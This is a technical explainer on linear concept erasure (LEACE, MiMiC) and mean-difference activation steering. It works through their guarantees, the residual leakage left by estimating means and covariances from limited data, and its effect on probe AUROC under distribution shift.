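# Mean-matching erasure and steering with limited data and under distribution shift

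## What mean-matching interventions guarantee, and on which data

Mean-matching interventions edit a neural network's internal activity so that two groups of inputs have the same average representation. An input's *representation* at a given layer is the vector of d numbers that the layer computes for it. Representations often encode properties that the network's users would rather it ignored. For example, a language model's representation of a short professional biography usually reveals the person's gender. Researchers call such a labelled property a *concept*. The concepts here are mostly binary, with a label Z equal to 0 or 1. The average representations of the two classes are μ₀ and μ₁, and δ = μ₁ − μ₀ is the *mean gap* between them.

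Two kinds of intervention act on this gap. Concept erasure changes the representations so that a simple classifier can no longer predict the concept from them. Activation steering moves the representations of one class onto those of the other, for instance so that a language model continues a toxic text as it would a harmless one. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) explain that erasure is poorly suited to steering because a model that cannot distinguish toxic text from harmless text may well produce more toxic text.

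Both interventions have exact mathematical guarantees for the distribution whose averages enter the formula. In practice, however, an engineer estimates those averages from a finite labelled sample and then applies the edit to other inputs.

### Probes and AUROC

Researchers test whether representations still carry a concept by training a *probe*, a classifier that predicts the concept's label from the representation x. A linear probe computes a score b + w·x, while a nonlinear probe is typically a small neural network. If a probe trained after erasure still recovers the concept, the erased representations have *leakage*.

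A common measure of a probe's success is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a study of erasure in shared image embeddings, define it through pairs. Draw one input at random from the positive class and one from the negative class, and let s₊ and s₋ be their scores. Then

AUROC = Pr[s₊ > s₋] + ½ Pr[s₊ = s₋].

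A perfect ranking scores 1 and a score unrelated to the label has an expected value of 0.5, however rare the positive class is.

### Why equal averages defeat linear probes

The goal of linear erasure is linear guardedness. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) says that representations linearly guard a concept when no affine predictor η(x) = b + w·x achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, which gives every input the same answer. This must hold for every loss that is convex in the prediction, which includes cross-entropy and the other usual training losses.

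Their central theorem is that this state is equivalent to δ = 0. One direction needs only Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Apply it within each class. With π for the share of inputs that have Z = 1,

E[L(η(X), Z)] ≥ (1 − π) L(b + w·μ₀, 0) + π L(b + w·μ₁, 1).

If μ₀ and μ₁ are the same vector μ, both terms on the right contain the same number b + w·μ, so the right-hand side is the loss of a constant predictor. No choice of w can then give a lower loss than the best constant predictor.

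Conversely, if the gap δ is not zero, a linear probe can beat the best constant predictor under cross-entropy loss. That constant predictor gives every input the probability π, and the derivative of the expected loss with respect to w at that point is E[(π − Z)X] = −π(1 − π)δ. This is nonzero, so a small step of w in the direction of δ lowers the loss. A 2023 EleutherAI post on the difference-in-means direction gives a sharper result, that under any convex loss that falls as the score moves towards the correct label, every linear predictor that beats the best constant has w·δ > 0. The post also justifies steering with this result, because among all vectors of a fixed length added to the representation, the one along δ has the best worst-case effect over such predictors.

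The theorem concerns expected loss, not ranking. He and colleagues point out that a linear score can still carry ranking information when the class means are equal. Suppose a score takes the values −2, 1 and 1 on three inputs with Z = 1, and 0 on three inputs with Z = 0. Both classes average zero, yet the AUROC is 2/3. He and colleagues add that a logistic probe trained to its optimum on guarded data outputs a constant, which has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. An AUROC of 0.5 for a probe trained and scored on the eraser's own fitting data therefore follows from the algebra and is not evidence about any other data.

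### The LEACE eraser

An affine map x ↦ Ax + b turns the gap δ into Aδ, so it achieves linear guardedness exactly when Aδ = 0. Sending every input to zero would qualify, at the price of destroying the representation. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the affine map that meets the condition with the smallest mean squared change to the representations:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X]).

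Here W = (Σ_XX^(1/2))⁺, where Σ_XX is the covariance matrix of all representations, with both classes taken together, and ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists. P is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣ_XZ, where Σ_XZ is the cross-covariance between representation and label. EleutherAI shows in a 2023 companion post on erasure with known labels that Σ_XZ = π(1 − π)δ for a binary concept. P therefore projects onto the line through Wδ.

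The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. First comes the subtraction of the overall mean. Multiplying by W then *whitens* the result: it rescales and decorrelates the coordinates until the variance is 1 in every direction. P keeps only the component along the whitened gap, W⁺ carries that component back to the original coordinates, and the map subtracts it from x. When the covariance matrix Σ = Σ_XX is invertible, all of this collapses to

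r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − E[X])] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

LEACE moves inputs of both classes along δ, by an amount that depends on the covariance, so that both class averages equal the overall average.

Belrose and colleagues illustrate the role of the covariance with four points in the plane. The points (1, 2) and (−1, 0) have label +1, and the points (1, 0) and (−1, −2) have label −1, so the mean gap is vertical. An orthogonal projection removes the gap by setting the second coordinate to zero, with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces the second coordinate with a copy of the first, sending (1, 2) and (1, 0) both to (1, 1), with a mean squared change of only 1. It can do this because the first coordinate holds no information about the label but some about the second coordinate, which LEACE uses to partly reconstruct it. Both maps remove the gap completely, and guardedness depends only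 on the gap δ. The covariance determines how much other information is preserved.

(Readers who consult Singh and colleagues will find the LEACE formula there with Σ^(1/2) where the whitening matrix should be. That version still equalises the means, but it is not in general the smallest change.)

### Two steering maps

Steering is one-sided. Take Z = 0 as the source class and Z = 1 as the target. The mean-matching translation is

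s(x) = x + μ₁ − μ₀ = x + δ if Z = 0, and s(x) = x if Z = 1.

Singh and colleagues prove that this translation changes the representations least, in mean square, of all affine maps that leave the target class unchanged and make the two class averages equal. Practitioners were already adding such vectors without that justification.

The mean-matching guarantee, however, covers only a narrow case of steering as usually practiced. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice as adding αδ to the representation, with a strength α that the user chooses. If only source inputs receive the vector, a gap of (1 − α)δ remains between the averages, so they match only at α = 1. If every input receives it, both averages shift by the same amount and the gap does not change.

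The second map of Singh and colleagues, which they call MiMiC, also gives the source class the target's covariance. With Σ₀ and Σ₁ for the two class covariances, both of full rank, it leaves target inputs unchanged and sends a source input to

s(x) = A(x − μ₀) + μ₁, where A = Σ₀^(−1/2) (Σ₀^(1/2) Σ₁ Σ₀^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₀^(−1/2).

In one dimension, A is the ratio of the two standard deviations, so the map stretches or shrinks the source class around its mean and then shifts it. If the two covariances are equal, A is the identity and the map is just a translation. The map matches means and covariances whatever the shape of the classes. If both classes are Gaussian, their whole distributions coincide after the edit, because a mean and a covariance determine a Gaussian.

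### One criterion for both, and its limit

Erasure and steering both make the class averages equal after the edit. The averages meet at the overall mean under LEACE and at the target's mean under steering. When the label of each input is known, least-squares erasure is, like steering, a shift along δ. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that removing the component along a unit-length steering vector is equivalent to LEACE if the data have zero mean and identity covariance.

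Experiments by Singh and colleagues on a dataset of web biographies are consistent with this. They trained a classifier to predict professions and measured the difference between men and women in its rate of correct identification, as a root mean square over 28 professions. With BERT representations, the difference fell from 0.155 to 0.137 after LEACE and to 0.141 after the translation. With GPT-2, it fell from 0.168 to 0.093 and 0.094, respectively. LEACE and the translation, which are built on the same criterion, thus had nearly the same effect. MiMiC reduced the difference further, to 0.093 for BERT and 0.070 for GPT-2, which suggests that some of the bias did not come from the difference in means.

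Matching the class means does not constrain any other property of the distributions. Suppose one class is entirely at 0 on a line, while half of the other is at −1 and half at +1. The means are equal, so no linear probe can beat a constant, but a probe that squares its input separates the classes perfectly. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, say that linear erasers protect only against linear probes, and note that matching both means and covariances does not guarantee nonlinear guardedness either.

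MiMiC does rule out the squaring probe, because it also matches the average products of pairs of coordinates. The Jensen argument therefore still holds when the probe takes these products as inputs along with the coordinates themselves. Differences in third and higher moments can remain, so other nonlinear probes may still succeed. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no tractable edit can both preserve the representation and stop an arbitrary nonlinear adversary unless the process that generated the data is known in detail.

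### What each map needs from the data

The three maps need different statistics, and the number of quantities to estimate grows quickly. The last column gives this number for d = 768, the dimension of all the embeddings that He and colleagues use.

| Map | Inputs it changes | Statistics to estimate | Distinct numbers at d = 768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-matching translation | Source class only | Two class means | 1,536 |
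| LEACE | All inputs | Two class means, one pooled covariance | 296,832 |
| MiMiC | Source class only | Two class means, two class covariances | 592,128 |

LEACE also needs the share of each class, which determines the overall mean. Once fitted, it runs on unlabelled inputs. Applying the steering maps requires knowing, or guessing, which inputs belong to the source class.

### Fitting data, held-out data, shifted data

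Each theorem above is about a distribution of representations and labels, and a finite sample with equal weight on every point is such a distribution. An eraser built from the sample's means and covariance therefore satisfies the theorem exactly on that sample, however small. The same is true of the translation, and of MiMiC as long as both sample covariances are invertible.

Three questions then need separate answers:

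- Does the guarantee hold on the *fitting data*, the labelled sample that supplied the means and covariances?
- Does it hold on *held-out data*, new samples from the same distribution?
- Does it hold on *shifted data*, samples from a different distribution?

A mean-matching intervention meets its guarantee on the data used to fit it, by construction. He et al. warn that guardedness on the fitting sample does not automatically carry over to unseen data. Simai et al. likewise note that the theorems for their nonlinear method describe ideal population conditions, which training on finite samples may not reach.

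The gap between class averages in a sample can differ from the gap in the population, as an example with six points shows. Suppose the whole population of class 0 is (0, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 4), and that of class 1 is (4, 0), (4, 2) and (4, 4). The class averages are (0, 2) and (4, 2), so the true gap is (4, 0), which is horizontal. If the fitting sample contains only (0, 0) and (0, 2) from class 0, and (4, 2) and (4, 4) from class 1, its averages are (0, 1) and (4, 3), and the estimated gap is (4, 2).

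Steering adds (4, 2) to class 0, which moves its two sampled points exactly onto the two sampled points of class 1. In the population, the same shift moves the mean of class 0 to (4, 4), while the mean of class 1 stays at (4, 2), so the edit overshoots by 2 vertically.

LEACE also fails to make the population averages equal. Fitted on the four sampled points, it is the map (x₁, x₂) ↦ (2, x₂ − x₁/2 + 1). This map sends both sample averages to (2, 2), but it sends the population averages to (2, 3) for class 0 and (2, 1) for class 1. It removes the original difference between the population averages and introduces one in the second coordinate, where they agreed before the edit. A probe that ranks inputs by the second coordinate, lower values first, has an AUROC of 0.5 on the fitting sample and 7/9, about 0.78, on the population.

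With more sampled points, the estimated gap would approach (4, 0) and the leftover would shrink at a rate that depends on the sample size and on d. Distribution shift can leave a difference even without estimation error. When fitted on all six points, LEACE has no estimation error and maps (x₁, x₂) to (2, x₂). If it is then applied to a new source in which every point of class 1 lies 2 units higher, the class averages after erasure are (2, 2) and (2, 4), and more data from the old source would not remove the difference.

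## The error left by estimated class means

How much of a class difference remains on new data after erasure depends on how precisely n labelled inputs determine the gap between the class means in d dimensions. In an appendix, He and colleagues estimate this for LEACE with what they call an order-of-magnitude argument. They assume the covariance is known, so the only error is in the class means.

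### The gap that remains after erasure

The argument uses whitened coordinates, scaled so that the covariance within each class is roughly the identity matrix. (The LEACE formula whitens by the pooled covariance instead, but the eraser comes out the same, because Σ⁻¹δ points in the same direction for both.) Suppose that a share p of the n fitting inputs is positive. Each coordinate of the positive class's sample average then has variance 1/(np), and each coordinate of the negative class's average has variance 1/(n(1 − p)). The errors of the two averages are independent, so their variances add:

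1/(np) + 1/(n(1 − p)) = 1/(n p(1 − p)).

The estimated gap is therefore δ̂ = δ + ξ, where δ is the true gap and ξ is an error with this variance in every coordinate.

The fitted eraser removes the direction of δ̂. If P̂ is the orthogonal projection onto that direction, the gap left in the population is (I − P̂)δ. Since the eraser removes δ̂ entirely, (I − P̂)(δ + ξ) = 0, and so

(I − P̂)δ = −(I − P̂)ξ.

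What remains is the estimation error, minus its component along δ̂. When the signal is strong, meaning that δ is much longer than ξ, δ̂ points almost exactly along δ and the other d − 1 coordinates of ξ survive. The expected squared length of the remaining gap is then

e ≈ (d − 1)/(n p(1 − p)).

The true gap does not appear in this expression, so classes that start ten times further apart end up with the same residual. Halving e requires twice the data.

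He and colleagues cover only erasure with a strong signal. The formulas below for weak signals and for steering extend their set-up and do not come from their paper.

### Weak signals

If θ is the angle between δ and δ̂, the remaining gap has squared length ‖δ‖² sin²θ. In high dimensions the part of ξ perpendicular to δ has a squared length close to e, while the part along δ is a single coordinate and hardly matters. Hence sin²θ ≈ e/(‖δ‖² + e), and

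squared residual ≈ ‖δ‖² e/(‖δ‖² + e).

For a strong signal, this reduces to e. For a very weak one, it is nearly ‖δ‖², because the eraser removes an almost random direction and leaves the concept nearly unchanged. At ‖δ‖² = e, half of the squared gap remains. A projection cannot lengthen a vector, so a badly estimated eraser never widens the whitened gap, although it can rotate the gap toward a direction in which the class means were equal.

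### Steering leaves the whole error

Mean-matching steering moves the source average from μ₀ to μ₀ + δ̂, which equals μ₁ + ξ, so the remaining gap to μ₁ is −ξ regardless of the signal. The expected squared length of this gap is E = d/(n p(1 − p)), which is almost equal to e. The overshoot of 2 in the earlier six-point example was this error.

Steering can therefore widen the gap it was meant to close, and on average it does so when ‖δ‖² is smaller than E. For example, if 500 inputs with d = 768 are split at random into two equal classes, the classes have the same population mean, but the fitted translation shifts one of them by a vector with an expected squared length of 768/125, or about 6.1. If the classes are Gaussian, a linear score can then tell shifted inputs from unshifted ones with an AUROC of about 0.96.

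Erasure avoids this because it moves each new input according to where that input lies along δ̂. If the classes barely differ in that direction, their averages barely move relative to each other. Steering adds the same vector regardless. A lower strength helps: with αδ̂ the gap left is (1 − α)δ − αξ, whose expected squared length is

(1 − α)²‖δ‖² + α²E.

This is smallest at α = ‖δ‖²/(‖δ‖² + E), where it equals ‖δ‖²E/(‖δ‖² + E), the weak-signal erasure formula with E in place of e. Although full strength is right for exact means, some strength below 1 brings the averages closer together when the means are estimated.

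Steering can still change a model's behaviour when the leftover gap is large. Suppose a later layer responds to one fixed direction w of unit length. The translation shifts the layer's input along w by w·δ + w·ξ, where the error term w·ξ has the variance of a single coordinate. With 1,000 balanced examples, its standard deviation is about 0.06, in units of the spread within a class. The error is small along any direction chosen in advance and large only in total across all d coordinates. That total matters for a probe trained to find the error and for any other information the model stores in the disturbed directions.

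### From a residual gap to an AUROC

Let two Gaussian classes have identity covariance and means a distance m apart. Along the line that joins the means, the difference s₊ − s₋ between a random positive score and a random negative score is normal with mean m and variance 2. It is positive with probability Φ(m/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Setting m² = e gives the reference value of He and colleagues:

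AUROC = Φ(√((d − 1)/(2n p(1 − p)))).

For d = 768 it works out as follows.

| Fitting inputs | Share of positives | Number of positives | e | Reference AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 3.07 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 7% | 700 | 1.18 | 0.78 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 50,000 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 0.7% | 700 | 1.10 | 0.77 |

The last column also gives, to two decimals, the break-even point for steering at full strength. With 1,000 balanced examples, the translation narrows the gap only if the best linear score on the unedited representations has an AUROC above 0.89.

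He and colleagues treat the value as a rough upper reference, because a real attacker does not know the direction of the residual and must estimate it from data with the same kind of noise. If the attacker uses the difference between class averages in a sample of n′ inputs, the separation along its estimated direction is about e/√(e + a) instead of √e, where a = (d − 1)/(n′ p(1 − p)). For an eraser fitted on 10,000 balanced inputs and an attacker with 2,000, this lowers the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.56.

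*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a synthetic experiment whose inputs have 1,024 independent standard normal coordinates. The label is the sign of the first coordinate, so the concept occupies exactly one direction. The researchers estimate the difference between the class means from a balanced sample, project it out, train a new logistic attacker on 2,000 other inputs and score it on 2,000 more. Over ten random seeds, the attacker's AUROC was 0.881 when the difference was estimated from 100 inputs and 0.572 when it was estimated from 8,000.

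With 100 inputs, e is about 41 and the true squared gap is 2.5, so the weak-signal formula leaves 94% of the squared gap. With 8,000 inputs, it leaves 17%. Allowing for the smaller spread of the first coordinate within each class, that 17% would give a perfectly informed attacker an AUROC of about 0.69. An attacker that compares class averages in 2,000 inputs would get about 0.58, close to the measured 0.572. For the eraser with 100 inputs, the same calculation gives 0.84, somewhat below the measured 0.881, probably because logistic regression uses a strong signal better than a plain difference of averages does.

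Jin and colleagues use the result to warn against the common inference that a model encodes a concept in several directions if a probe can still detect it after one direction is removed. Here the concept had only one direction, and the eraser had removed a different one.

He and colleagues' held-out linear attackers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554 on real embeddings of face images, with erasers fitted on roughly 93,000 images. This is the order of magnitude expected from the reference.

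### The rarer class sets the error

With n₁ positives and n₀ negatives, n p(1 − p) equals n₁n₀/(n₁ + n₀), which is always below the size of the smaller class. A sample of 10,000 with 7% positives therefore estimates the gap only as well as a balanced sample of about 2,600. More positives would help, but more negatives make little difference. Another 90,000 negatives lower the reference AUROC only from 0.78 to 0.77, and adding even more would not lower it further. Discarding negatives to balance the classes is worse, giving an AUROC of 0.85 with 700 of each.

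He and colleagues encountered this problem in chest radiographs. The concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, and the permitted task was detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Their variant of LEACE, TC-LEACE, removes the concept gap separately among images with and without the diagnosis, so it needs a separate estimate for each group. Images without pneumothorax seldom show a tube, and the eraser had only about 100 positives in that group, which makes e at least 7.7. The formula for weak signals implies that the eraser removes less than half of the squared gap in this group, unless a linear probe could detect the tube with an AUROC of about 0.97 before erasure. A logistic attacker reached 0.651 in this group after TC-LEACE, compared with 0.608 after ordinary LEACE, and He and colleagues link the difference to the scarcity of positives.

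This imbalance is common in work on concept activation vectors, which are directions that separate examples of a concept, such as striped textures, from randomly chosen inputs. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) note that a typical concept in a widely used image dataset has about 50 examples, whereas random inputs are easy to obtain. They prove that a vector computed as a difference of averages has total variance tr(Σ)/N, where N is the number of random inputs, Σ is their covariance matrix, and the trace tr(Σ) is the sum of the coordinates' variances.

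The theorem holds the concept examples fixed and describes how much the vector varies across draws of the random inputs. That variation vanishes as N grows, but the error from having only 50 concept examples remains. In separate experiments, Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of concept examples and found that the vectors generally became more stable as the number grew, for image, tabular, text and image-text models. They add that a larger set may still represent the concept badly, which no variance formula detects.

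### Effective dimension and paired examples

Outside whitened coordinates, the trace of the covariance takes the place of d. If both classes have covariance Σ, the expected squared length of ξ is tr(Σ)/(n p(1 − p)). Whitening sets every variance to 1, so the trace equals d, but in ordinary coordinates a few directions may carry most of the variance. One measure of effective dimension is the trace divided by the largest variance in any direction. Suppose that 20 of 768 directions have variance 1 and the others 0.01. The trace is then 27.5, and a steering vector fitted on 10,000 balanced inputs has an expected squared error of 0.011, compared with 0.31 if every direction had variance 1. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026), which is about detecting hallucinated reasoning steps from a model's hidden states, states that the effective dimension is often far below the width of the layer.

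This helps steering more than erasure, because a linear attacker can give large weights to directions of low variance, which has the same effect as whitening. Against an attacker with ample data, every direction with any variance counts fully, and the residual keeps its d − 1 terms. A smaller effective dimension is a better guide for attackers that have little data or that penalise large weights.

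Another way to reduce the error is to collect examples in pairs that differ only in the concept, such as the same sentence about a man and about a woman. The estimate is still the difference between two averages, but whatever the two members of a pair share cancels out. If their coordinates have correlation ρ within pairs, n/2 pairs give each coordinate of ξ the variance

4(1 − ρ)/n,

compared with 4/n for a balanced sample of unrelated inputs. At ρ = 0.9, 5,000 pairs are worth 100,000 unpaired inputs, and the reference AUROC for d = 768 drops from 0.65 to 0.55. The gain applies to the population that the pairs represent. If they all follow one sentence template, they estimate the gap for that template very precisely.

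### A formal sample-size guarantee

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Streaming Principal Component Analysis*, prove a guarantee for a close relative of erasure. Principal component analysis keeps the k directions along which the data vary most. In their fair version, these directions must also be orthogonal to the mean gap between two groups and to the leading directions in which the groups' second moments differ. An algorithm that sees only a sample cannot meet these conditions exactly, so Lee and colleagues define success through two tolerances. With a chosen high probability,

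- the retained variance is within ε_o of the best fair solution, and
- ‖Π_U V‖ ≤ ε_f, where V holds the k directions as columns and Π_U projects onto the forbidden ones.

Since the mean gap lies among the forbidden directions, ε_f caps the gap in the reduced data at ε_f times its original length.

Their theorem gives a number of samples that suffices for an algorithm that reads the data in blocks and never stores them all. When part of the mean gap lies outside the second-moment directions, the number includes the term

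σ²/(p_min g_min² η²).

Here σ measures the spread of the data, p_min is a lower bound on the share of the rarer group, g_min is a lower bound on the length of that part of the mean gap, and η is at most of the order of ε_f. For data with unit variance in every direction, σ² grows in proportion to d. The residual derivation is a rough calculation, but it leads to the same dependence as this rigorous proof. For a strong signal, keeping sin θ below η takes roughly d/(p(1 − p)‖δ‖²η²) inputs, so the required sample grows with the dimension and with the rarity of the smaller group.

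They also agree that a weaker gap requires more data. This is because the tolerance ε_f is relative to the size of the original gap. With the same amount of data, a weak gap leaves a small residual, but that residual is a larger fraction of the gap.

The guarantee assumes bounded data with light tails, and it omits constants and logarithmic factors. Other terms in the bound grow with the inverse square of the permitted failure probability. An engineer therefore cannot use it to determine whether 10,000 embeddings are enough. The number it gives is sufficient, but fewer embeddings might also be enough.

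### A probe at chance on the fitting sample

This error doesn't show up on the data used to estimate the means. In the earlier example, 500 inputs in 768 dimensions have coin-flip labels. Unless the points are specially arranged, a linear score can fit any labelling of them, so a probe trained before erasure reaches an AUROC of 1 on the sample. A new probe trained after LEACE reaches only 0.5, which LEACE guarantees on the data used to fit it. There was no concept to erase, even though this drop looks like complete success. On new inputs, any probe has an expected AUROC of 0.5 both before and after erasure.

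The eraser that Jin and colleagues fitted on 100 inputs in 1,024 dimensions produces the same fall from 1 to 0.5 on the inputs used to fit it. The concept was real in that case, and an attacker trained on new data still reached 0.881.

A probe trained on the eraser's sample gives a constant output, so it scores 0.5 on any dataset, even held-out inputs. Jin and colleagues therefore call an exact 0.500 on test data "only an algebraic sanity check". To detect the residual, the attacker has to train on labelled inputs that the eraser never used.

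## The error left by estimated covariances

The formulas for the residual gap assumed a known covariance. In practice, LEACE and MiMiC estimate it from a sample, and at d = 768 a covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries. Errors in those entries affect MiMiC's guarantee, but for a binary concept they do not change what a retrained linear attacker can recover after LEACE.

### LEACE removes the estimated gap under any covariance estimate

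Let δ̂ be the estimated mean gap and S any invertible covariance estimate. Up to a constant shift, the fitted eraser multiplies each representation by the matrix

A = I − δ̂ δ̂ᵀS⁻¹ / (δ̂ᵀS⁻¹δ̂).

When A is applied to δ̂, the fraction cancels and leaves Aδ̂ = δ̂ − δ̂ = 0. Conversely, if Av = 0, then v is a multiple of δ̂. The *kernel* of A, the set of vectors that it sends to zero, is therefore the line through δ̂, whatever S is. This includes S = I, for which A is the orthogonal projection that removes δ̂.

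The eraser thus removes the entire mean gap in the fitting sample, however bad the covariance estimate is. It removes the entire population gap δ only if δ̂ is parallel to δ, whatever the choice of S. The choice of S determines how far the eraser moves the representations.

With fewer inputs than dimensions, S has no inverse, so LEACE uses the pseudoinverse. He and colleagues show that a direction without variance also has no covariance with the label. If δ̂ and S come from the same sample, the estimated gap δ̂ therefore lies within the span of the directions that vary, and the kernel is still the line through δ̂. If S is singular and comes from another corpus, the general LEACE formula does not remove any part of δ̂ outside the span of the directions that vary in that corpus.

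### Why retrained linear models do not notice the covariance

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove that if two projections have the same kernel, retraining a linear model on training data transformed by either one gives the same predictions on every input. The result applies to models that use the representation only through an inner product θ·x, such as linear and logistic regression, and requires the loss to have a unique minimiser.

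The proof uses an invertible linear map F that turns the output of one projection into the output of the other. F exists because if two inputs coincide after one projection, their difference is in the shared kernel, so they also coincide after the other. For any weights θ on the first version of the data, the weights F⁻ᵀθ give the same scores on the second. Both training problems therefore have the same set of possible predictions, and the same predictions are optimal in both.

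"Every input" includes held-out and shifted data, so the residual formulas derived for a known covariance also apply to an eraser with a poor covariance estimate, as long as the attacker is linear, retrained and unregularised. Because F is invertible, the two versions also contain the same information for nonlinear classifiers, although a particular network may extract it more easily from one version than from the other.

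Regularisation breaks the equality because a penalty on the length of θ depends on the weights themselves and not only on the scores they produce. If one eraser leaves the informative direction at a tenth of the scale that another does, the attacker needs weights ten times as large there to produce the same scores, and a squared penalty on them is a hundred times as high. The attacker may then perform worse although the data contain the same information, so an audit with a strong penalty can make an eraser look safer than it is. A related problem arises when the attacker has fewer training inputs than dimensions. A linear score can then usually separate the training labels perfectly, in which case the unpenalised logistic loss has no minimiser.

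With a mild penalty, the difference is small. On chest radiographs, He and colleagues compared LEACE with SPLICE, an eraser proposed by Holstege and colleagues (He and colleagues call it SPLINCE). SPLICE has the same kernel as LEACE but preserves the covariance between the representation and a chosen task label. For retrained linear models, the results of the two erasers differed by at most 0.003 on new patients, and by at most 0.009 when the researchers fitted the erasers on the embeddings to be released.

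### What covariance error costs LEACE

The choice of S matters when nobody retrains the layers that read the erased representation, as is usual inside a language model. Holstege and colleagues tested this on Llama models with sentence openings such as "the plumber wanted that". They measured how strongly the odds of "he" over "she" as the next word depend on two scores of the profession, one for its stereotypical association with men and a factual one that separates "waiter" from "waitress". Their comparison includes SAL (spectral attribute removal), which for a single concept score is the orthogonal projection with S = I.

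In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit increase in the stereotype score multiplied the odds by 3.59 before erasure, 0.80 after SAL and 0.85 after LEACE, so the two erasers suppressed the stereotype about equally. A one-unit increase in the factual score multiplied the odds by 15.71 before erasure, 5.90 after SAL and 12.14 after LEACE. By ignoring the covariance, SAL destroyed much more of the information that the researchers wanted to keep.

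In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues found similar damage when they removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, which is worse than predicting each token from its frequency alone (2.90). SAL also lacks LEACE's constant term, so the covariance may not explain the whole difference. They fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens, so the experiment compares using a well-estimated covariance with using none.

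A noisy estimate falls between these extremes. LEACE moves an input x by a multiple of δ̂, and the multiple depends on w·x, where w = S⁻¹δ̂/(δ̂ᵀS⁻¹δ̂). Part of the movement brings the class means together, which any eraser has to do. The rest comes from variation within each class, and the true covariance makes it as small as possible. For Gaussian classes with a common covariance, an S estimated from n inputs increases the mean square of this part by a factor of about

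n/(n − d).

The factor is 2 at n = 2d and 1.11 at n = 10d, and it grows without limit as n falls towards d.

Ignoring the covariance by setting S = I avoids estimation noise, but makes the within-class movement larger than the minimum by a fixed factor. It is the better choice when this factor is smaller than the one caused by estimating the covariance. The fixed factor is at most (κ + 1)²/(4κ), where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest within-class variance across directions. At κ = 10 the worst case is about 3, and an estimated covariance does better than this worst case once n exceeds roughly 1.5d. But if δ̂ lies near a direction of maximal or minimal variance, the fixed factor is close to 1. If it is 1.1, ignoring the covariance is better until n reaches 11d, which is about 8,400 inputs at d = 768.

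Estimating LEACE's pooled covariance does not require labels, so an engineer with few labelled inputs can estimate S on a large unlabelled set from the same source and use the labels only for δ̂.

### Where covariance error enters MiMiC

MiMiC promises to match covariances as well as means, so here the estimate affects the guarantee itself. The fitted map sends a source input x to Â(x − μ̂₀) + μ̂₁, where Â is the matrix A of the MiMiC formula with sample covariances in place of the true ones. Write ε₀ = μ̂₀ − μ₀ and ε₁ = μ̂₁ − μ₁ for the errors of the two class means. New source inputs have mean μ₀, so after the edit their average is μ̂₁ − Âε₀. Subtracting the true target mean μ₁ leaves the gap

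ε₁ − Âε₀.

For the plain translation, Â = I and the mean gap is ε₁ − ε₀, which is the error ξ in the estimated mean difference. If both means were exact, the gap would be zero for any Â, so covariance error alone doesn't create one. It does harm by amplifying the error in the source mean.

After the edit, the covariance of new source inputs is ÂΣ₀Â, which should equal Σ₁. The equality is exact when the sample covariances S₀ and S₁ replace Σ₀ and Σ₁, so the guarantee holds on the fitting data. For new data, suppose both true covariances are the identity and the sample covariances are I + E₀ and I + E₁, where E₀ and E₁ are small errors. The edited covariance is then about I + E₁ − E₀, so the errors of the two classes combine as they do for the means.

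### How sample eigenvalues spread

These errors are not small unless n is many times d. The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are the variances along its principal axes. If the true covariance is the identity, all of them equal 1. The eigenvalues of a sample covariance from n inputs instead spread over an interval that the Marchenko–Pastur law gives for large n and d:

(1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))².

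At n = 2d, the eigenvalues of the estimated covariance run from about 0.09 to 2.9. The population varies just as much along the axes with small eigenvalues as along the others. The small eigenvalues appear because, among so many directions, there are always some along which the sampled points happen to lie close together.

MiMiC then divides by the square roots of the source eigenvalues. Along an axis with sample variance 0.086, it stretches the data by a factor of 1/√0.086, or 3.4, to reach a target variance of 1. The true source variance along that axis is already 1, so new source inputs end up with a variance of 11.7. Along an axis with sample variance 2.9, the same scaling shrinks their variance to 0.34.

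The table shows this example for d = 768. Both classes are Gaussian with identity covariance, and the target's mean and covariance are known exactly, so all the error comes from the source sample. The last column is the AUROC of a probe that scores each input by its squared distance from the target mean, with edited source inputs as positives and target inputs as negatives.

| Source inputs | Sample eigenvalues | Squared mean gap, translation | Squared mean gap, MiMiC | AUROC of squared-distance probe after MiMiC |
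|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 (2d) | 0.09 to 2.9 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7,680 (10d) | 0.47 to 1.73 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.92 |
| 76,800 (100d) | 0.81 to 1.21 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.56 |

The classes had equal covariances, so the translation was the right map, and the same probe would score about 0.50 after it. MiMiC instead introduces a difference between the covariances. With ten source inputs per dimension, the extra mean gap is already negligible, but the probe still separates the classes well because it adds up small variance errors over all 768 directions. A sample large enough to match the means can be far too small to match the covariances.

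### Fewer inputs than dimensions

A sample of n₀ source inputs, centred on its own mean, spans at most n₀ − 1 dimensions, and its variance is zero in every direction orthogonal to that span. If n₀ is at most d, the dimension of the representations, the sample covariance S₀ therefore has no inverse square root and MiMiC is undefined. Llama 2 7B has 4,096-dimensional representations, so MiMiC needs more than 4,096 examples from the source class alone.

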